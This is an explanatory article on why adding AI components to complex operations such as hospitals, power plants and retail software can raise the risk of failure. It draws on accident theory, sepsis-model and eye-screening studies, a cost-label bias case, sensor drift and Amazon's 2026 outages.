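# How adding AI to complex operations can raise the risk of failure

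## What changes when AI is added to a complex operation?

An operational system is the set of people, machines, software and procedures that together keep a service running. A hospital ward, for example, includes nurses and doctors, infusion pumps, patient-record software, the drug round and the handover at the end of a shift. Power grids, payment services and air traffic control centres are also operational systems. Many of these systems now contain AI components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some AI components make predictions, such as how much electricity a city will draw at six o'clock, and some give advice, such as which patient a doctor should see next. Others, called agents, take actions in other systems, such as changing the settings of a cloud service.

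An AI component can do its own job well and still make the operation around it less safe. The ideas that explain this come mostly from the study of industrial accidents, and most predate today's AI.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies, no amount of extra warnings and safeguards will prevent every serious accident. Two properties distinguish these technologies.

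Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that lead to events people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A fault in one stage may then show up as an odd temperature somewhere else. An assembly line has no such cross-connections, so people can understand a fault in the middle of it.

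The other property is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, because when one part gives way, nobody can isolate it from the rest. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, since a substitute can cover for an absent teacher.

Perrow's model case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half the reactor core melted in 1979. Three of the four things that failed had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse.

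Adding an AI component can make an operation both more complex and more tightly coupled. Perrow's marks of a complex system include feedback loops, interconnected subsystems and indirect information. A model that reads from the laboratory system, the bedside monitors and the staff rota, and then writes to a nurse's task list, plausibly adds some of each. If the hospital also cuts the staff who used to do that work by hand, it loses some of the slack that keeps coupling loose. Hospitals have little slack to spare. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, describes many health care organisations as complex in his sense, but only hospitals as tightly coupled too.

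Designers can also make a system less complex and less tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy (duplicate parts and extra safety devices), which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design or remove the dangerous material from it.

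### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the critics of Perrow named above, disputes the more basic assumption that no accident will happen if no component fails. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the Mars Polar Lander, a lost NASA spacecraft, as a counterexample. When the craft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement generated spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had worked from a requirement that treated such signals as evidence of landing, so the software shut down the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

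Leveson therefore separates safety, the absence of accidents, from reliability, the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable, but sometimes prevents a disaster by doing so. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, quotes the sentence that sums up her position: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

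The same thing can happen with an AI component. For example, a model might forecast how full an emergency department will be, and a procedure might divert ambulances when the forecast is high. The diversions empty the department, the next forecast drops, the ambulances all come back at once, and the department overflows. This can happen even if every forecast is accurate and the dispatchers follow the procedure exactly.

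Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another.) They see much current AI safety work as dealing only with components: training a model towards desired behaviour, testing it on benchmarks, probing it for known failures, and adding filters to catch unsafe output. They accept that good results on such measures are necessary for safety but say they are not sufficient, because harm also depends on the people, incentives and procedures around the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews the literature on benchmarks and similarly finds them an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a deployed system is safe.

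Kroll and colleagues rely on historical cases, not all of which support their argument as clearly as the Mars lander does. They present the Chernobyl disaster as a case of components interacting while each worked as its designers had imagined. Perrow instead classes it as an avoidable accident in which designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes. He also holds that plain component failures cause vastly more accidents than strange interactions do. If he is right about that, improving a component is still very valuable, but it isn't enough to establish whether the operation is safe.

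### Risk, and four ways to change it

Risk, in its simplest form, is how often harm occurs multiplied by how bad it is, added up over the different kinds of harm:

Risk = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise treats risk as a function of frequency and severity, and adds that no system has zero risk. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and that level differs, for example, between a commercial airliner and the same aircraft in military use. Engineers use the term "hazard" for a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions turn bad. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard even if they miss each other.

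A new component can change the risk in four ways.

- It removes old errors. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, describe a ship-refuelling system in which a model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown.
- It adds new kinds of error. The National Academies committee mentions a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a mistake few people would make.
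- It changes what people do. Leveson notes that as people move from doing a task to supervising the machine that does it, their errors shift towards omission, i.e. failing to act.
- It changes how much work passes through. Air traffic managers can raise throughput by flying aircraft closer together, which uses up the safety margin.

In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, staff draft 10,000 orders a month, 100 of them with a wrong dose, and a pharmacist catches 90 percent of those errors. The hospital then starts using AI to draft the doses. This removes 70 of the old errors but adds 20 of a new kind, leaving 50 errors a month in the drafts.

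| Situation | Orders a month | Wrong doses drafted | Share caught | Wrong doses reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| AI drafts, pharmacist checks as before | 10,000 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| AI drafts, pharmacist checks less closely | 10,000 | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| The same, with more orders | 14,000 | 70 | 70% | 21 |

The component halved the drafting errors, but in the last row the number of patients who get a wrong dose has more than doubled. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of orders. The rate per order has also risen by half, from 10 to 15 in every 10,000. Whether the extra orders count as added risk depends on what would have happened to those patients without them.

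Even when AI reduces the number of errors, total harm can rise if the new errors are more severe. In the second row, three of the five errors that get through are of the old kind and two are new. If a new error does five times as much harm as an old one, the total harm is 3 + (2 × 5) = 13, compared with 10 before the AI was added.

Flehmig and colleagues propose including human factors in the risk formula by multiplying the usual risk by a number between 0 and 2 that represents how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together. A number above 1 means a poor fit, which increases the risk. They apply this to the refuelling system only in qualitative terms, so the method does not yet measure the size of the effect.

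### How a learned component differs from ordinary software

If a hospital wants an alarm for dangerous potassium levels, a programmer can write a rule that sounds the alarm when the reading exceeds a certain value. Anyone can read the rule, and a tester can try values on either side of the limit. If the hospital wants an alarm for patients "about to deteriorate", engineers will more likely train a model, which contains millions or billions of internal numbers if it is large. They collect past records, label the patients who did deteriorate, and have an algorithm adjust the numbers until the model's errors on those records are small.

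A learned component has no complete specification. Training examples take the place of written requirements, as the National Academies committee explains, and nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that for an input between known examples, the model will give an answer between the known answers.

A machine-learning model's correctness is also statistical. Training rarely removes every error, and a model with no errors on its training data may still make them on new data. The National Academies report compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of some critical subsystems. The two rates are not quite comparable, because other sensors or later images may correct a misread image before it causes a system failure. Still, the first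 rate is at least 50 million times the second, and a model with a tenth as many errors would still have a rate at least 5 million times as high. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly said in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent accuracy.

Finally, a model's behaviour depends on its training data. If the data contain gaps, wrong labels or an accidental pattern like the snow behind the bears, the model can learn the flaw. Engineers cannot find that flaw by reading through the model's numbers, the way they could find a faulty rule by reading it.

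Kroll and colleagues are wary of the idea that machine learning is a wholly new kind of engineering, and they blame it for the widespread abandonment of the practice of writing down requirements. Ordinary software has always produced surprises, and the Mars lander's specification was complete enough to follow but still wrong. The National Academies committee, however, finds that much of the established knowledge about checking software does not carry over to components that have no specification. These positions are compatible, because the old methods for checking a component may need replacing while the old lessons about whole systems still hold.

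### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that it was built to its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what people need in the place and for the purpose it will be used. Verifying the deterioration alarm might mean confirming that it flags the promised share of cases in records held back for testing. Validating it means finding out whether patients on this ward, with these nurses on this rota, get help sooner.

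An AI component can accurately predict what it was built to predict and still be wrong for the task it is used for. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health care providers used to pick out high-risk patients for additional care. Its developers used each patient's past health costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Checking how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because costs were the wrong thing to predict.

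Some validation also has to wait until the component is in use. Engineers can test how well a model recognises when an input is unfamiliar by showing it examples they held back, but the result holds only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs it will later receive. The National Academies committee states that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

### The claim under examination

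Adding an AI component to an operational system can raise the risk of failure when validation, human oversight or knowledge of the operating context is immature. Human oversight is how people are meant to notice, correct or stop the component's errors. The operating context is the population, equipment, staff, workload and procedures where the component is used. Immature means missing, untested or not yet adequate for the AI's task, so whether an arrangement is mature depends on the use. For example, having a nurse read every suggestion may be adequate oversight for a model that advises on doses, but may provide no oversight if the model sets the pump directly.

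Adding AI to a complex operation raises the risk of failure only under some conditions. The comparison is with the same operation without AI, which had its own errors. How far maturity can reduce the risk remains open. In Perrow's view, some complex and tightly coupled operations will have accidents however carefully people prepare, and an AI component that adds complexity or tightens the coupling makes this worse. In Leveson's view, designers can reduce the risk to a level that society accepts if they look for hazards in the whole system, not just faults in its parts.

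## Why can an AI that passed its tests fail where it is used?

Engineers test an AI component on a particular dataset, such as two years of records from three hospitals. The results apply to a fourth hospital only to the extent that it resembles those three. A distribution shift is any difference between the data engineers used to build or test a component and the data it receives in use. There are three kinds of shift, which often occur together. A component can also fail without any shift if the staff have no way to use its output.

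### Four kinds of mismatch

The inputs an AI receives in use may differ from those in its tests. In many richer countries, trained staff dilate the patient's pupils and photograph the retina with a fixed table-top camera. In poorer countries, field workers often use handheld cameras on undilated pupils. Earlier work cited in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* found that this cuts the proportion of gradable images by about 20 percent. A model trained only on clear photographs has not been taught to handle these poorer images.

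The base rate (how common a condition is among the people tested) may be different where the AI is used. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is one example. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared four US health systems and found sepsis in 2.2 percent of hospital encounters at one and 7.1 percent at another. Where a condition is rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the model is just as good at telling sick patients from well ones.

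The same readings may go with a different outcome where the AI is used than they did in its tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the scores. They then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, from clinical research, hospital quality reporting and public health surveillance. For the same patients and scores, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. At every alarm threshold, a larger share of alarms was correct under the research definition, which the model had learned from.

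Finally, the AI's output may not be useful in the workflow. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied a sepsis alert in two county emergency departments in Houston. Among the 2,253 patients who had sepsis and triggered an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. The alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so even a timely score could go unseen until then.

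### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The Houston alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, the best-studied example of all these problems. Epic Systems, a leading US maker of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 gave each fact in a patient's record a fixed weight and turned the weighted total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic had built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert to staff, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8.

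Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent tests of version 1, which covered more than 900,000 encounters, and found an AUC of 0.65. Nine of the eleven results came from a single research letter on nine hospitals, where the AUC ran from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range in every hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder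 to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

Another result, from the University of Michigan's own hospital, first drew wide attention to the problem. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalisations and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, 7 percent of all those with sepsis.

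Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but it had measured something different from what a hospital needs to know.

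Epic also used antibiotics as a model input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Once the order is in the record, the patient's score rises, and a few hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A retrospective test counts this as a successful early prediction, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information that gives away the answer the model is supposed to predict.

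*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on what clinicians already suspected. The study calculated accuracy three times across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time excluding more of the later scores. The strictest calculation used only scores from before staff had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood culture or lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

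| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of this fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So leakage probably accounts for part of the drop. But the model without it did little better than chance at that stage, so removing the antibiotics would not have been enough to make version 1 useful.

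Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and got good results. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited a 44 percent reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics arriving about 40 minutes sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found in its own study that emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. MetroHealth sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors. A mediocre score may still help if it reaches someone who can act on it quickly, so Epic's reply is some evidence that the operating context matters, but it doesn't support the accuracy figures Epic originally gave its customers.

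### How many alarms are correct?

Three numbers describe how an alarm behaves at a given threshold.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who set off the alarm.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't set it off.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct.

Sensitivity and specificity each concern only one group, the sick or the well. PPV mixes the two groups, so it also depends on how many people are in each, i.e. on the prevalence:

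PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, and the bottom line adds those who are wrongly flagged.

In data from Michigan, the newer version of Epic's model had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients had sepsis. At those rates, 410 out of 10,000 patients would have sepsis, and the alarm would catch 246 of them. It would also go off for 17 percent of the 9,590 without sepsis, or about 1,630 people. So 246 of the 1,876 alarms, or 13 percent, would be correct.

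At a hospital where 1.8 percent of patients have sepsis, the same alarm catches 108 of the 180 cases and wrongly flags about 1,669 of the other 9,820 patients. Only 6 percent of the alarms are correct, so staff have to look at more than 16 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with fewer than 8 before. The model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and neither has its AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. A hospital that chose the model by its AUC would therefore have no warning that a larger share of the alarms would be false.

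In practice, the base rate seldom changes alone. The 1.8 percent base rate comes from MetroHealth, where Wong and colleagues found that 20 percent of the newer version's alarms were correct, not 6 percent. Specificity there was 96 percent, perhaps because MetroHealth's patients were less complicated than Michigan's and healthy ones were easier to recognise. The higher specificity more than made up for the lower base rate. The formula is exact, but using it to predict a new hospital's PPV requires first measuring the sensitivity and specificity there.

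### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

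Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after each had switched to version 2. Each had tuned it on its own past records. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold at the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
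| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of its alarms were correct. Version 2 also performed much better than version 1 when the researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Some leakage may remain, since Dutta and colleagues found that their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order.

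A threshold score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory, even though both sites had tuned the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's, its staff would have had more false alarms. A locally tuned model therefore still needs local testing. Wong and colleagues couldn't determine how much the tuning had helped, because no site ran version 2 without it.

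They also found a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless the patient's blood count has come back. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score in time. At Emory the figure was 10 percent. The difference depends partly on how fast each hospital draws and processes blood, which has nothing to do with the model. The researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures above, so the share of all sepsis cases caught was lower than 60 percent.

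Live alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and all four sites already had alerts from version 1. They did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

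### Counting patients and counting predictions

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes has many chances to be wrong about that patient. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Researchers can judge such a model by whether it flagged the right patients or by whether each score was right when it appeared.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the same data to evaluate version 2 of the model at both the patient level and the prediction level. The data covered 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model. The hospitals were running it in a silent trial, in which it scored live data but nobody saw the scores.

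| Method of counting | AUC | Alarms correct | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

To count by patient, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. To count by prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight.

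A patient might score above the threshold at ten separate hourly checks over three days and develop sepsis a few hours after the last one. Counting by patient gives one correct alarm, while counting by prediction also gives nine false ones, because sepsis was still more than eight hours away at the other nine checks. The model's measured performance also benefits from the shorter stays of patients without sepsis, who had little time to trigger a false alarm. Their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

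Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern at their four sites. Counting each prediction separately, they found that staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one that followed within four hours. Their AUCs for single predictions were 0.75 to 0.86, clearly better than the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found. Wong's sites had tuned the model and the study used a different method, so it's hard to know how much of the gap is due to either.

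Hospitals often mute repeat alarms for a few hours because staff may stop paying attention if most alarms are false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then blocked the correct alarm that followed.

Whether to count by patient or by prediction depends on how the hospital uses the score. Counting by patient is a reasonable guide if a nurse checks once whether a patient belongs on a watch list. If the software interrupts someone every time the score crosses the alert threshold, counting by prediction is closer to what that person will experience. A vendor who reports only an AUC by patient leaves out the number a ward manager needs to plan the work.

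### Eye screening in Thailand

An earlier case shows how an accurate model can fail when the setting can't supply the images it needs. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a 2019 paper, reported that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Google had developed a model that could grade photographs of the retina about as well as a specialist, and the paper tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were clear enough for a grader to judge, so the test couldn't show what would happen with unclear ones.

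Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. They found that it required better images than busy clinics with few resources could reliably provide. Nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The technology site Fudzilla reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Slow or broken internet connections also delayed screening, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. The system was meant to cut the wait for a result from up to ten weeks to about ten minutes, but patients whose photographs were rejected did not get the faster result.

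Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing if someone has planned what happens next. Google at first arranged for patients with ungradable images to be sent to an eye specialist automatically. According to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google then changed the procedure so that specialists would review the image and the patient's records before deciding.

Later evidence from Thailand is much more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked its work, and its specificity was practically the same as theirs. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. A specialist also reviewed every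 image as a safeguard, so the results support using the system with specialists more strongly than using it without them. Google has since reported, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, that the tool has screened over 200,000 patients worldwide, but that count doesn't show how many people kept their sight.

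## How do unchecked data cause failures in a working system?

An AI component can fail even in the setting its developers built it for if its data are faulty. Faults can enter at four points. The first is training, where developers use past examples with labels meant to give the right answer, and a label may record the wrong thing. The second is the live data the component receives from instruments or records, and the third is the documents in which some components look things up. The fourth is the records that engineers later use to judge or retrain the component, because people act on its output and their actions change those records.

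### Why data faults are often silent

Ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message when something breaks, but faulty data rarely has that effect. A program can check that a temperature is a number between −40 and 200, but not that it is the real temperature. If the numbers are in the right format, the model returns a normal-looking prediction even when they are wrong.

To find a fault in the data, someone has to compare the data or the model's output with what is really happening, which is often slow or difficult. For example, nobody can check a forecast of a patient's health in one year until the year has passed. If a fault raises a model's error rate from 2 to 3 percent, no single mistake looks unusual, so only a count over many cases will reveal the increase. The count will look normal if it is based on records with the same fault.

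### Labels: health spending in place of medical need

The model that American health care providers used to identify high-risk patients had a fault of this kind in its labels, and it underestimated Black patients' needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to study the model's inputs, its scores and what its developers had trained it to predict. Companies seldom let outsiders see this information. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

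The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gave them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked the doctor of anyone above the 55th to consider the programme.

The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already hold the figures, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including poor access to transport, competing demands from work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. The model did not use race as an input,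 but it learned to predict lower costs for patients who got less care.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would have passed a conventional validity test. The gap appeared only when researchers compared the scores with patients' health. The number of recorded illnesses is an imperfect measure of health too, because it includes only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

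The researchers estimated the effect on the programme with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores when the label was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. A hospital that mainly wants to control spending might therefore prefer the cost label, but it should not treat the score as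 a measure of need.

The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758, so the fault was largely fixable once somebody looked for it. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of label was hiding it.

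### Live feeds: sensors, units and codes

Even a component with a good label depends on the data it receives each day. In power plants, waterworks and factories, much of that data comes from sensors. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which includes a fictional example of a model that warns of generator failures 30 days in advance.

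Suppose one of that model's inputs is the temperature of a bearing, which normally runs at 70 °C and has tended to fail soon after reaching 85 °C. As the sensor ages, its readings fall another degree below the true temperature each month. After a year, the sensor reads 73 °C when the bearing is at 85 °C. The model reports a low risk of failure, which would be correct for a bearing at 73 °C. This is called sensor drift, and it can continue unnoticed for a long time because every reading is plausible.

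CISA also warns of model drift, a loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift over time. For example, the plant might start running the generator harder, so bearings now fail at 80 °C. The sensor readings would still be accurate, but the relation between temperature and failure would have changed.

The two problems need different remedies. Retraining may fix model drift, but if the sensor is at fault, a retrained model would learn to treat 73 °C as dangerous and would give false alarms once someone replaced the sensor. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new data, which is good advice only if someone is also checking the instruments.

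A change of units or codes takes effect all at once. If a new sensor sends Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a healthy bearing appears to be at 158 degrees, and somebody will probably notice. If a new flow meter reports imperial gallons instead of US gallons, every reading drops by about 17 percent, which could be mistaken for a quiet day. Codes can also change meaning. An old controller might send 0 when a pump is off, while its replacement sends 0 when it has no reading. The model would then treat a broken connection as a pump that is off. CISA notes that many plants have older equipment without standard data formats, as well as products from many suppliers.

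The guidance recommends several checks that bear on these faults:

- Record the AI component's inputs as well as its outputs, with timestamps, so that engineers can trace a bad answer back to its data.
- Train staff to compare the output with another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.
- Set safe operating limits for the equipment, and watch for unusual patterns in the AI's behaviour.
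- Find out in which conditions the component gives unreliable results, and how its false alarms compare in number with the true ones.
- Decide in advance how poor the component's performance must be before the plant goes back to a system without AI.

Different checks catch different faults. In the bearing example, an alarm set at 85 °C does not go off because the sensor reads 73 °C, and a search for outliers may miss the fault because the readings change so slowly. A technician with a separate thermometer would find it at once. The thermometer has to be independent of the sensor, though. If staff calibrate both against the same faulty reference, their readings will agree but be wrong. The agencies recommend these checks but do not give figures for how many faults they catch.

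### Consulted documents: Amazon's outages of March 2026

Many AI assistants search an organisation's documents for passages that look relevant to a question, then pass them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This lets the assistant answer questions about things not in its training data. But if a document is out of date, the answer may be too.

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, customers saw the wrong delivery times during one on 2 March, which reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. Another, on 5 March, reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to a faulty software deployment.

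The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Amazon was gathering its retail engineers to discuss the problems. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of these incidents, along with a "high blast radius", meaning that one change affected many systems. It also said that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were not yet fully in place. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

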